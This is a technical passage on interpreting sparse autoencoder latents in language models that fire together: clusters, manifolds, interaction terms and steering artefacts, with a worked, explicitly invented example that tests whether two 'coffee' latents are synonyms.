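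Some of the difference comes from the size of the change, because the three directions together are 1.9 times as long as one. With the size roughly matched, a single latent produced the codes in 1 of 90 texts and random directions did so in 6 of 2,400. The confidence intervals for the single latent and the group overlap slightly. In a matched comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, 5 of 24 answers to unrelated prompts contained broken text with a group of three latents and 3 of 24 did with a single latent, which is too close to show a separate group effect. The method also subtracts the directions at every token, even where the latents don't fire, so it doesn't show what each latent contributes where it normally fires.

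### Steps outside the normal range

Large steering steps might also make two unrelated latents seem to have similar effects, because both damage the text. In Qwen, a strength of −1000 made the activation vector about 1.6 times as long and turned it by about 50 degrees. Steps of the same size in random directions reduced vocabulary variety by about a third, so part of any effect at this strength comes from pushing the vector too far. Mueller and colleagues' steering, at five times each latent's maximum activation, has the same weakness.

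Common checks for damaged text can miss recycled phrases because they look for very short outputs or a single word repeated many times. In the disclaimer experiment at +500, such a check flagged none of the 96 answers, although most of them did recycle phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also measure the variety of the vocabulary. They found that the text's probability under the unsteered model is a poor substitute for this measure, because recycled phrases are more predictable than a real change of style.

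Keeping steering strengths within the range of a latent's usual activations reduces the risk of producing unusual vectors. Ablation never removes more than the latent contributed, but it can still produce such vectors, especially for latents that nearly always fire together. If the coffee direction is present on every mention of espresso, removing it leaves a combination the model has rarely or never processed. The change in output may reflect the model's response to an unfamiliar vector as well as the loss of the coffee direction.

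## When should features that fire together be read as a group?

A coffee latent and a morning latent often fire together, but we can interpret them separately. If both fire on a sentence, it mentions coffee and the morning. We have to interpret some other latents together, because their combination means something that neither label describes. These latents are not synonyms, since exchanging them would change the meaning.

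### Clusters of latents

Clarke and colleagues searched for such groups in seven dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 49,152, and in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They linked latents that fired on the same tokens and weighted each link by the pair's Jaccard similarity. Many latents had many weak links, so the researchers deleted links below a threshold. They set the threshold for each dictionary so that the largest remaining cluster had at most 200 latents. Most latents then had no links, and the rest formed clusters.

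Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity partly because it is low when one latent fires much more often than the other. Their clusters therefore leave out most pairs of a common latent and a much rarer one, such as coffee and espresso.

Wider dictionaries had fewer and smaller clusters, but some decline in joint firing is unavoidable. If the width doubles from 24,576 to 49,152 and about 30 latents are still active per token, the average pair fires together a quarter as often, even if all latents are independent. Cluster sizes also depend on the threshold, which differed between dictionaries. Comparing joint firing with chance gives better evidence because it accounts for how often each latent fires. Pairs that fired together more often than expected by chance were also less common in wider dictionaries.

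Clarke and colleagues suggest that a narrow dictionary might have one latent for red and another for circles, which fire together on a red circle, while a wide dictionary has room for a separate red-circle latent. Some clusters may therefore reflect the dictionary's width rather than how the model represents the concepts.

### Combinations with their own meaning

The clearest example is a cluster in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One latent, the hub, fires on all of these phrases, and when it fires alone it indicates "one of". The table shows what the other latents add.

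| Latents active besides the hub | Typical phrase |
|---|---|
| "One of n" | "one of five members" |
| "Some of" | "some of the youngsters" |
| "All of" | "all of them" |
| "One of n" and "all of" | "each of", "both of" |
| "Some of" and "all of" | "most of" |
| "Some of" and "all of", with "some of" stronger | "many of" |
| "Some of" and "all of", with "all of" stronger | "almost all of" |

The "all of" latent is thus active on "most of", where its label is false. Someone who took the labels of both active latents literally would conclude that the text refers to some of the items and to all of them. The latents' relative strengths also matter, since knowing only which latents fired would not distinguish "many of" from "almost all of". The blending also depends on the dictionary, since a similar cluster had more distinct categories in a sparser dictionary for the same layer (L0 of 22 instead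 of about 80).

In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, a cluster of eight latents covers the days of the week. Seven of them each fire on one day. Clarke and colleagues found that the eighth marks day names whose token doesn't begin with a space. It fires most strongly on "Tuesday", so its top examples make it look like a second Tuesday latent. But GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Friday" with and without the space, and on the version without it, the eighth latent is about as active as the Friday latent. A real synonym of the Tuesday latent would not fire on Friday at all, so the difference appears only when we look beyond the strongest examples. Other latents like the eighth distinguish British from American spellings, "ist" from "ism", and "German" from "Germans".

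A latent that acts as a modifier can also look as if it has several unrelated meanings. In the vision models that Klotz and colleagues studied, the attributes "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might share a latent for yellow, combined with other latents for the part of the bird. If each attribute is matched to only one latent, all three could match the yellow latent, which would then seem to represent three different things. Matching each attribute to a set of latents can reveal that the attributes have yellow in common.

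These examples show that combinations can have their own meaning, but not how often this happens. Clarke and colleagues looked for interpretable clusters among Gemma clusters of five to seven latents, and report that Gemma's clusters were generally harder to interpret than GPT-2's. They also found that most latents could be interpreted on their own, even within clusters. They based their interpretations on activations and example texts, so we don't know whether the models' later layers use the combinations in the same way.

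### Words with several readings

Latents can also fire together when only one of their concepts applies but the text does not make clear which. A cluster of five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small fires mainly on the word "how". One latent responds mostly to questions, such as "How did you guys meet?", and another to matters of degree, such as "how difficult this issue is". Clear cases mainly activate the latents for the matching reading. Phrases like "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement, split the activation between latents.

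Gemma has a similar cluster for possessives. It distinguishes named people or groups ("Fisher's exact test"), generic people ("the sellers' promise") and things ("the valve's stem"). Between any two of these categories, one latent's activation falls roughly linearly as the other's rises.

Joint firing means something different here because coffee and morning can both be present at once, while the readings of "how" are alternatives. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the mixture may represent the model's uncertainty about the meaning. It could also come from the dictionary's limited resolution. If the model has a definite representation for an unusual use of "how" but the dictionary has no latent for it, the best reconstruction may mix two neighbouring latents. To separate these explanations, we would have to check whether the model's predictions are also divided between the two readings.

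This kind of joint firing might persist in wider dictionaries. More latents could represent more readings of a text, but several might still need to fire together on a pun or a line of poetry.

### Related latents that clusters miss

A cluster of latents in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the number words from "two" to "ten", but not on "one" or on digits. The activation strengths of two of these latents follow the size of the number. To find out why "one" was missing, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect the words from "one" to "ten". A latent that fires most strongly on "one" had a higher cosine similarity with the probe's direction than the cluster's latents did, but it rarely fired with them.

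The "one" latent is related by direction to the latents in the cluster but is missing from a graph based on joint firing. Absorption has been suggested as a possible cause. A simpler reason to expect little joint firing is that "one" and "two" are never the same token, so latents that each respond to a single number word can't fire together. The latents in the cluster fire together because some of them respond to several numbers.

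We should also be careful about inferring that the latents have similar directions, because each cosine is between a latent and the probe. Two directions that each have a cosine of 0.5 with a probe can have any cosine from −0.5 to 1 with each other.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. According to Clarke and colleagues, Engels and co-authors found that the latents for days of the week map out a circle and treated that circle as one feature with several dimensions.

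To see why one direction is not enough, number the days from 0 to 6 and suppose that the model represents day t as

cos(2πt/7) u + sin(2πt/7) v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. The value along u narrows the day down to at most two possibilities, and we need the value along v to choose between them. Neither direction has a clear meaning alone, but together they represent the day and its place in the week.

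A dictionary can reconstruct this circle with just three latents pointing 120 degrees apart. One or two of them are active for each day, with a total activation of up to 2. It can also use seven latents, one for each day, with only one active at a time and a total activation of 1. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the seven latents if the dictionary has room for them.

The seven latents for the days of the week belong together, but neither activation similarity nor decoder cosine would group them. They never fire together, so their activation similarities are all 0. Their decoder cosines are 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. If every day also had a shared weekday component equal in length to the circle's radius, the cosines would rise to 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05, which is still a wide range for one group.

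Bhalla and colleagues studied such curved families of concepts, which they call manifolds, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Days, colours, ages and temperatures all formed smooth shapes. When they moved the activation vector gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the output word probabilities changed smoothly, so the model appears to use these shapes.

In their terms, a dictionary captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs all of it, and tiles it if different latents cover different regions. Tiles may hardly overlap, or several redundant latents may cover each region, which they call dilution. In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, capture was best when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, the manifolds were split across unrelated groups of latents, and with more, they were diluted.

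In Llama, five types of dictionary all seemed to produce diluted manifolds. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction even when there were already far more latents than the number of dimensions each manifold needed. To represent calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 and one for the 1980s would together identify 1987, though neither represents that year on its own.

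### Separating structure from association

To find the latents of a manifold, we can use the fact that they either fire together or avoid each other unusually often. But associated concepts also fire together. Bhalla and colleagues try to separate the two with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. Let s_j be 1 if latent j fires and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of firing the probability

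p(s) ∝ exp(Σ C_jk s_j s_k + Σ r_j s_j)

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The number r_j accounts for how often latent j fires, and the coupling C_jk measures how strongly j and k are related once the other latents are taken into account. Latents that capture a manifold together should have positive couplings, and tiles that avoid each other should have negative ones.

This removes some associations but not all. In the earlier example where coffee and morning were associated only through lifestyle articles, their coupling is 0 if the dictionary has a latent that marks such articles. But if people simply tend to drink coffee in the morning, the association is direct and remains. In the earlier invented sample of 100,000 sentences, 400 mention both, 1,600 only coffee, 4,600 only the morning and 93,400 neither. For these two latents alone, the coupling is

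¼ ln[(400 × 93,400) / (1,600 × 4,600)] = 0.41

This is positive, as it would be for two latents that represent one concept between them.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability of joint firing separated the three groups most clearly, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation failed. However, the groups are also different topics, so a measure of topic could have passed the same test. The test therefore doesn't show that the couplings distinguish parts of one concept from associated concepts. A harder test would include two manifolds whose concepts often appear in the same texts, such as days and times of day.

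The method found a group that nobody had labelled in advance, which seems to represent degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But Bhalla and colleagues describe recovering groups this way as unreliable, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern of joint firing less clear.

### Interaction terms in the decoder

An ordinary decoder treats a combination of latents as the sum of their separate contributions. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolySAE* that this is wrong for compounds such as "Starbucks", which means more than "star" plus "coffee". An ordinary dictionary must either give the company its own latent or represent it with the star and coffee latents, which would fire the same way if the two concepts merely occurred together.

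Their design keeps the ordinary encoder but adds terms to the decoder for pairs and triples of latents:

â = b + Σ h_j d_j + Σ h_j h_k d_jk + (terms for triples)

Here d_jk is an extra direction that the decoder adds only when latents j and k are both active. Learning a separate direction for every pair would take too many parameters, so all pairs share a small set of directions, typically 64. For GPT-2 Small, this addition makes the autoencoder only about 3% larger.

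The extra direction could represent the brand, leaving the star and coffee latents to represent their own concepts. But the decoder adds the same direction to a mention of Starbucks as to a token where the two latents fire together by accident, if their strengths are the same in both cases. Any distinction has to come from training, which should give a pair a large interaction only if the extra direction usually improves the reconstruction.

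Koromilas and colleagues checked whether the interactions simply reflect how often latents fire together. In GPT-2 Small, a pair's interaction strength had a correlation of 0.06 with its number of joint firings, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of activations in an ordinary dictionary.

The second figure is a poor baseline because covariance is calculated from activations, so it rises almost automatically when two latents fire together more often. Interaction strength depends only on the decoder's weights and has no built-in link to co-occurrence. A fairer comparison would be another weight-based measure, such as decoder cosine in an ordinary dictionary. The 0.06 correlation shows that frequent pairs don't generally get strong interactions, but random weights would also give a correlation near zero, so it isn't evidence that the interactions represent compounds.

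The content of the interactions is better evidence. The pair for star and coffee was active on "Starbucks", and a pair for genetics and "mod" on "genetically-modified". A language model rated 70,000 pairs for how well the interaction matched a compound of the two concepts, and 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of random pairs would score as high.

Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 towards 27 compounds, using 12 prompts for each. For example, adding the directions for Canada and oil made the model write about the Keystone XL pipeline. The intended word rose in the next-token ranking in 230 of 324 cases and fell in 3, and the new design did better than an ordinary dictionary for 21 of the 27 compounds. But the steering vector was d_j + d_k, the sum of the two latents' ordinary directions, without d_jk. The experiment therefore suggests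 that training with interactions improves the ordinary directions, but it doesn't test the interactions.

### Groups that share a topic

Other researchers group latents that fire together over longer stretches of text. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla and colleagues wanted to predict what a model would learn from a dataset of preferred and rejected responses. Single latents were often too narrow for this, so the researchers clustered latents that tended to fire together.

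For each cluster, the researchers measured how much more its latents fired in preferred responses than in rejected ones. This difference predicted how the cluster's activity in the model's own responses would change after training, with an R² of 0.9.

Such accuracy doesn't require the latents in a cluster to mean the same thing. One cluster covers texts about Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine and worship. If the preferred responses discuss religion more often, latents for all of these topics will become more active together. But a researcher who wanted to remove only Christian doctrine from the model's computation could not treat the cluster as a list of synonyms, because removing all its latents would also remove Jewish worship.

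Winnicki and colleagues built their graph of biology latents from a textbook and found that it reflects the book's organisation. When they mapped the latents according to which ones fired together, the chapters on inheritance, biotechnology and the respiratory system each activated latents in a different region. Sections of the respiratory chapter activated overlapping areas within one region, but these areas had different centres.

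They did not use the chapter labels to draw the map, but when choosing which latents to include, they considered whether a latent's activity was concentrated in particular chapters or sections. This selection makes groups that match chapters more likely, so the result is not fully independent evidence. Even a perfect match would show only that the groups recover topics, as with the code-and-mathematics lobe that Li and colleagues found.

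Groups chosen with outside labels are easier to interpret because the labels show what the members have in common, which a graph of joint firing can't. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) trained classifiers to predict a word's part of speech from a dictionary's latents. A classifier using only 498 latents matched one using the whole dictionary, and 12% of those latents were used for more than one part of speech. The latents in such a group need not fire together. One might respond to place names and another to tools, but both would help identify nouns.

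### Sets of active latents and changes in meaning

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether latents act like words in a list of properties. If latents did, we could compare two inputs by comparing their sets of active latents, and "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". They put each of 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …", added up to five suitable adjectives, and recorded which latents were active on the noun itself.

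Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that were active on the noun alone. The share switched off grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the active set changed much more than the change in meaning would suggest. The main results come from Gemma 3 270M, but models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same general pattern.

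Sparse autoencoders can avoid this. In a toy model with known features, a combined input to a sufficiently wide dictionary activated nearly the same latents as its parts did separately. A strict TopK dictionary can't do this in general, because it always activates the same number of latents and has to drop one for each it adds.

In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in a previous layer, so the information may have been available to the model before the latent stopped firing. When a latent was lost, the encoder's value before the threshold was usually close to zero rather than strongly negative, so the adjective had not pushed the vector far in the opposite direction. It would help to know how strongly these latents fired on the noun alone, since losing many weak activations matters less than losing a few strong ones.

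Absorption could explain part of the loss, if a latent for yellow tools replaced a general latent for tools. But Matryoshka dictionaries, which researchers designed to reduce absorption, showed similar losses.

Bolik and colleagues also compared sets of active latents with human judgements. In most categories, the overlap between a member's latents and the category's had almost no correlation with how typical people found that member. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. The overlaps did group words into broad categories, such as birds, but usually somewhat less well than the cosine between the model's original activation vectors.

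These results suggest that the exact set of active latents shouldn't be treated as a description of meaning. Two mentions of the same object can activate quite different sets, and a group that is fully active in one context may be only partly active in another. However, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the loss came from the added meaning, because it did not include paraphrases, and adding a word also changes the noun's position and the text before it. If a paraphrase switched off just as many latents, most of the loss would have to come from the change in wording.

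## How is a single pair of features tested?

This example uses two invented latents, A and B, from the same dictionary for a language model whose activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions. Both are labeled "references to coffee", and their activation similarity is 0.85. All counts and effects given for them are also invented.

Several relations could produce a score of 0.85. Two synonyms could reach it if each missed a few of the other's inputs. A narrower latent with 72% of a broader latent's energy would also score √0.72 ≈ 0.85, and latents for two concepts that nearly always appear together might too. To tell these cases apart, we can start with quick checks on existing text, then write test sentences, and finally change the model's computation.

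### Counting on all texts and within topics

Suppose A and B always fire with the same strength, so that we can calculate their activation similarity from counts alone.

| Texts (invented counts) | Tokens | A fires | B fires | Both fire | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,250 | 0.85 |
| Café reviews | 200,000 | 4,400 | 4,700 | 4,200 | 0.92 |
| Everything else | 9,800,000 | 600 | 300 | 50 | 0.12 |

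If the correlation were purely topical, A and B would fire independently within the café reviews and share about 103 tokens there. They share 4,200, so the topic alone can't explain the correlation. But synonyms should also fire together outside the reviews, and A and B seldom do. Something common in café reviews and rare elsewhere seems to connect them.

### How far to trust the counts

Firings cluster within documents, because a review that mentions coffee once will probably mention it again. If we treat every token as an independent observation, we overstate how precisely we know the similarity. At least one of the two latents fires on 5,750 tokens. If these were independent, a 95% interval for the similarity would run from about 0.84 to 0.86. If they came in groups of 16 from the same document, and the tokens in each group all behaved alike, we would have only about 360 independent observations,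 and the interval would run from about 0.82 to 0.88.

The remedy is to resample whole documents. We draw N documents at random, with replacement, from a corpus of N and recompute the similarity. We repeat this about a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. Suvorikova and colleagues resample documents when they compare dictionaries, using the same draw for every pair of dictionaries because the results for different pairs are correlated.

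Resampling can't supply documents that the original sample lacks. Suvorikova and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which one document in 200 belonged to a rare type with a large effect on the results. They drew 200 samples of 64 documents each. The rare type was missing from 145 samples, and all 145 sets of intervals missed the true values. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true values in only 27.5% of samples, rising to 72% with 256 documents per sample and 92.5% with 1,024.

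If B fired 2,000 times without A in one very long list of teas, the similarity between A and B would fall from 0.85 to 0.72. We can check whether the score already depends on such a document by recomputing it with each document left out in turn. To check whether the sample is missing such a document, we need more text or more varied text.

Even a perfect interval applies only to the mix of texts used to compute it. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five TinyStories-1M dictionaries and found that they matched less closely on family stories than on animal stories. With 768 stories on each topic, the difference in average matching cost was 0.02639 (95% interval 0.02277 to 0.03002). This compares latents from different training runs, so it doesn't directly measure how a pair within one dictionary behaves. But in a second run of the analysis, the researchers attributed 0.00956 of the difference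 (interval 0.00716 to 0.01195) to changes in activation similarity, and the rest to changes in how much energy each latent had. Activation similarity can therefore shift with the topic even when the latents stay the same.

The average shift was small. The cost is 2(1 − activation similarity), so an increase of 0.00956 means that the average similarity of matched latents fell by about 0.005. Individual latents changed more noticeably. In 91 of 120 tests, the share of a latent's mass that went to particular counterparts differed significantly between the two topics.

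The first interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of stories. When Suvorikova and colleagues instead estimated the uncertainty from the variation between the five seeds, the interval was 0.01585 to 0.03687, nearly three times as wide. With more text, we could estimate the similarity of A and B more precisely for this dictionary, but we still would not know whether another training run would produce a similar pair.

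### Reading the inputs where only one fires

Latents A and B each fire without the other on 750 tokens. These tokens are more informative than the strongest examples, which probably come from tokens where both fire and may be why both latents got the same label.

Suppose we read 50 random examples of each kind. The examples where A fires alone describe people grinding beans at home, farmers harvesting coffee, and shops raising the price of instant coffee. The examples where B fires alone describe customers ordering tea, hot chocolate and croissants. A seems to represent coffee, and B seems to represent things people order in a café.

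A disagreement may have a trivial cause: the inactive latent may have been just below its threshold, or a TopK rule may have cut it off because other latents had larger activations. We can check this in the encoder's values before the cutoff. If none of the examples in a sample of 50 has a certain property, up to about 6% of all such inputs could still have it.

If the two samples had looked alike, A and B would still be candidate synonyms. But we came up with the café hypothesis by reading these examples, so we need new sentences to test it.

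### Minimal pairs that break the correlation

A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ in one respect. In café reviews, coffee and café orders nearly always occur together, but we can write sentences in which they don't. For example, we can start with "At the café counter, she had a coffee" and replace "coffee" with "tea", "café" with "kitchen", or both, which gives four versions including the original. The setting has to come before the drink because a language model's activation vector for a token depends only on that token and the text before it.

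The table shows each latent's average activation on the drink word over 40 such sets of sentences, scaled so that its average for coffee in a café is 1.

| Setting and drink (invented results) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Café, coffee | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Café, tea | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen, coffee | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Kitchen, tea | 0 | 0.05 |

Replacing coffee with tea lowers A by 0.95 on average and B by 0.05. Replacing the café with a kitchen lowers A by 0.05 and B by 0.90. So the two latents respond to different things, even though they fire together on most inputs in the corpus.

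However, these sentences always express the concept of coffee with the word "coffee", so A might respond only to the word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes this problem for latents that seem to represent reasoning. A latent that detects a single cue word can separate texts with reasoning from texts without it, and steering with the latent can make the model produce the cue word more often. The latent may still contain no information about the reasoning.

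We therefore also need pairs that separate the word from the concept. "Coffee table" keeps the word and removes the drink, while "flat white" does the opposite. Translation also removes the word. When Ronge and colleagues translated their café passage into German and Japanese, the general coffee latent still fired on the terms for coffee, which is evidence that it isn't tied to the English word. Another latent, labeled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, failed this kind of test because it also fired strongly on "exposure" in a sentence about photography.

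Some edits, such as replacing "she" with "he", should leave both latents' activations unchanged. If these edits change the activations as much as replacing "coffee" with "tea" does, the latents are too sensitive to wording for the test to work.

### Comparing the decoder cosine with a baseline

Suppose A and B have a decoder cosine of 0.12. To decide whether this is high, we need to know what cosine two unrelated latents would have.

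The simplest baseline is a pair of random directions in d dimensions. If we use one of them as the first coordinate axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the average squared cosine is 1/d. Positive and negative cosines are equally likely, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 0.021 for 2,304 dimensions. A cosine of 0.12 is almost six standard deviations above zero, so it looks like strong evidence of a relation against this baseline.

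But decoder directions aren't spread evenly. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a dictionary whose decoder directions have 2,048 dimensions. A reader computed the cosines between its more frequently firing latents and found a variance of 0.002, compared with 0.0005 for random directions. A typical cosine was therefore about twice as large as it would be between random directions.

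The random baseline is close to the lowest value that a wide dictionary can reach. Suvorikova and colleagues cite a lower bound on the average squared cosine between m directions in n dimensions:

average squared cosine ≥ (m − n) / (n(m − 1))

For 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the square root of this bound is 0.019, only slightly below the random baseline of 0.021. If the directions cluster at all, typical cosines can easily be much higher than that baseline, and someone who relied on it would then find far too many related pairs.

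Other pairs from the same dictionary make a better baseline. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine over all pairs to summarise a dictionary, but judging a single pair requires the whole distribution. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, few enough to compute them all. If A and B have a cosine of 0.12 and 1% of pairs have a higher one, the average latent has about 160 others that are closer to it than B is to A. A fairer comparison uses only pairs whose firing rates and activation similarity are close to those of A and B. If 30% of those pairs have a cosine above 0.12, the cosine between A and B is not unusual.

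The baseline should also reflect how we found the pair. If we chose B because it was A's nearest neighbour by decoder cosine, we should compare the pair with other nearest-neighbour pairs. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 768 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.12 with a given latent. But in an example from Leask and colleagues, a GPT-2 Small latent's nearest neighbours in a dictionary of 768 latents had cosines of around 0.3 with it, even though the dictionary contained no counterpart to it.

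Synonyms that fire together should have a cosine close to 1, so a cosine of 0.12 counts against A and B being synonyms, whichever baseline we use. A cosine above the baseline would suggest only that the directions are related.

### Removing and adding the latents

Next we compare how removing each latent changes the model's output. We remove the latent from the model's own activation vector, not from the dictionary's reconstruction, so reconstruction error doesn't affect the comparison. Balcells and colleagues use the reconstruction but store its error before removing a latent.

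The table shows the average changes in the scores of two groups of next words. We remove the latents on texts where both fire, and we steer with them on neutral texts at each latent's normal activation strength.

| Intervention (invented results) | Coffee words, such as "espresso" | Service words, such as "waiter" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Remove B | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Remove both | −1.4 | −1.1 |
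| Steer with A | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Steer with B | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Steer with both | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A mainly affects coffee words and B mainly affects service words, whether we remove or add the latents. As a control, we can remove random latents that fire about as often and as strongly as A and B. Hoang and colleagues did this for groups of latents. If removing the random latents has the same effects, the effects aren't specific to A and B.

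Removing both latents lowers the score for coffee words by 1.4, close to the 1.3 that we get by adding the separate effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a way to express such differences as a fraction. It measures how much of the variance in the model's behaviour remains unexplained if each latent has a fixed effect of its own. For two latents, let y_0, y_A, y_B and y_AB be the scores after removing neither, A, B and both. If we remove each latent independently half of the time, the unexplained fraction is

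I² / (I² + M_A² + M_B²)

where

I = y_0 − y_A − y_B + y_AB (the interaction defined earlier)

M_A = y_0 + y_B − y_A − y_AB

M_B = y_0 + y_A − y_B − y_AB

For A and B, this fraction is 0.2% on coffee words, so their separate effects explain nearly everything. For two synonyms that mask each other, removing either one might lower the score by 0.2 and removing both by 1.4, which would make the fraction 20%. The fraction can't exceed a third for such a pair, even if removing either latent alone has no effect.

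Masking can be substantial in real models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. A few attention heads, which are components that copy information between tokens, are mainly responsible for choosing the name, and others act as backups. Removing all eleven heads together reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 1.30, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.67. For eleven random heads, the individual effects added up to roughly the joint effect. This result is for attention heads, but the latents of a dictionary could mask each other in the same way.

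As with the disclaimer latent, testing at one steering strength is not enough. Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with a latent for tennis and asked it to complete "My favorite sport is". The model chose baseball without steering and soccer at a steering coefficient of 1, and it wrote about tennis only at a coefficient of 2. A test at a coefficient of 1 alone would have suggested that the latent represents sport in general.

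We also need prompts that can distinguish between the explanations. For example, Ronge and colleagues' "references to coffee" latent responds to the letters "coff". When they steered against it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A test that used only prompts about drinks could have missed this.

### Repeating the test in another dictionary

The results so far could depend on one training run, so we look for counterparts of A and B in a dictionary with another seed or width. Failing to find them is weaker evidence of this dependence in some dictionaries than in others. Paulo and Belrose found that latents from different seeds matched less well in dictionaries that were wider or had more active latents per token, and better in dictionaries trained for longer.

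A counterpart should also have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests this for image models by removing a latent in one dictionary and its match in the other. If e(x) and e′(x) are the resulting changes in the output, the error is

Σ‖e(x) − e′(x)‖² / Σ‖e(x)‖²

The error is 0 if the two effects are identical, 1 if the matched latent has no effect, and 2 if the effects are equally large but perpendicular. Because the second dictionary may have split the original latent into several, the method also includes replacements built from multiple latents. One such replacement is a weighted sum of the contributions from all the second dictionary's latents, fitted to the original latent's contribution.

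Suppose A's counterpart has an error of 0.2, while B's best match has an error of 0.9 and a weighted sum of latents approximates B with an error of 0.3. The second dictionary then seems to represent café orders with several latents, perhaps one for drinks and one for food. We should measure the error on texts we didn't use to fit the weights, since a sum over thousands of latents can fit almost anything. We should also repeat the minimal pairs with the new latents, because the relation between A and B might have changed even if both have counterparts.

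A result that recurs across seeds can still be an artefact. *Open Source Replication & Commentary* reports a cluster of rarely firing latents that shared an encoder direction but not a decoder direction. The cluster made up about 60% of the dictionary, and on one input 95% of its latents fired at once. Their average encoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with that of a similar group from another seed. But no one could interpret the rare latents, and they contributed almost nothing to reconstruction quality. One reader suggested that they were dying, and that training pushed all of them towards whichever direction made them fire least. This would happen with any seed, so it is worth varying the width, the L0 or the training objective as well.

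### Reaching a verdict

A and B are best described as latents for associated concepts, coffee and café orders, and B needs a new label. Each fires on some inputs where the other doesn't, they respond differently to the minimal pairs, and their effects differ. The table lists other possible results for two latents that often fire together.

| Verdict | Pattern of results | Finding that would overturn it |
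|---|---|---|
| Synonym | The inputs on which only one fires don't differ in meaning. Minimal pairs change both latents alike. The decoder cosine is close to 1, and steering with either has the same effect on the same texts. | A minimal pair that reliably changes one latent but not the other |
| Sub-concept | The narrower latent fires only on instances of the broader concept. Near misses within that concept silence only the narrower latent. Absorption may leave gaps in the broader latent's firing. | Inputs outside the broader concept on which the narrower latent fires consistently |
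| Associated concept | Each latent fires alone on meaningful inputs. Minimal pairs separate the latents, and their effects on the output differ. | New minimal pairs in which both latents follow the same concept, so that the earlier differences came from wording |
| Parts of a compound | Where both fire, the text has a meaning that neither label describes. Removing both affects this meaning in a way that the separate effects don't predict. | New texts on which the separate labels and effects are enough to explain the combination |
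| Training artefact | The relation disappears with another seed, width or L0, or it recurs but the latents have no consistent meaning or effect. | Latents in a differently trained dictionary that reproduce both the relation and its effects |
| Undecided | There are too few exclusive inputs, the intervals are too wide, or the firing patterns and effects point to different verdicts. | Larger samples or new minimal pairs that repeatedly favour one verdict |
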